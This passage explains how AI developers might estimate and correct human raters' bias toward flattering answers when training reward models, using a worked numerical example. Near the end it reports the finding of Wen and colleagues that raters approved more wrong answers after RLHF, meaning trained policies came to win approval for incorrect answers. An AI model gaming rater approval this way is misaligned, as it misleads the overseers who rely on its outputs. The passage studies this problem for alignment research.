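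A weaker assumption is to specify only which biases people have and estimate their size from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that infers short-sighted planning or impatience along with people's preferences. This can work if the specified biases include the one that matters, but a bias toward flattery, for example, can be estimated only if someone thought to include it.

Another possibility is to look at how a decision comes about. In the paper's example, a poker player, Alice, holds a very strong hand against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have inferred from his confidence that he is ahead. These opposite aims lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, one could read the code to see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, provided that the variables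 mean what their names suggest. With human raters, someone would first have to identify the corresponding variables in a brain.

For AI developers, the most practical assumption is that raters make the same kinds of errors on questions with known answers as on other questions. Suppose the flattering answer's true lead is −0.8 on one checked question and 0.2 on another, and raters choose it 70% and 86% of the time. Those choices correspond to leads of 0.85 and 1.85 in r_h, so k is 1 and b is 1.65. If 60% of raters then prefer the flattering answer on an unchecked question, its lead in r_h is 0.41 and its estimated true lead is 0.41 − 1.65 = −1.24. The flattering answer is therefore probably worse than the alternative, even though most raters prefer it.

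Experts' choices are behaviour too, so the theorem also applies to them. Using those choices to measure u assumes that the experts' errors are small. Deciding which experts to trust also takes judgement, and the paper cites evidence that cultures and individuals differ in what they consider rational. In one study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

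A developer who only wants a safety margin just needs a limit on the bias. If k is 1 and b lies between −0.5 and 0.5, a lead of 0.85 in r_h means a true lead between 0.35 and 1.35, so the flattering answer is better. If b could be anywhere between −2 and 2, the true lead could be anywhere between −1.15 and 2.85, and the developer can't tell from the labels which answer is better.

Both the estimate and the limit come from checked outputs, but the developer needs them for the new policy's outputs. Wen and colleagues found that raters approved more wrong answers after RLHF than before, so a bias measured on the earlier answers would have been too small for the later ones. To estimate proxy error on the new outputs, a developer has to check some of them too, or assume that the raters' bias did not change with the policy.
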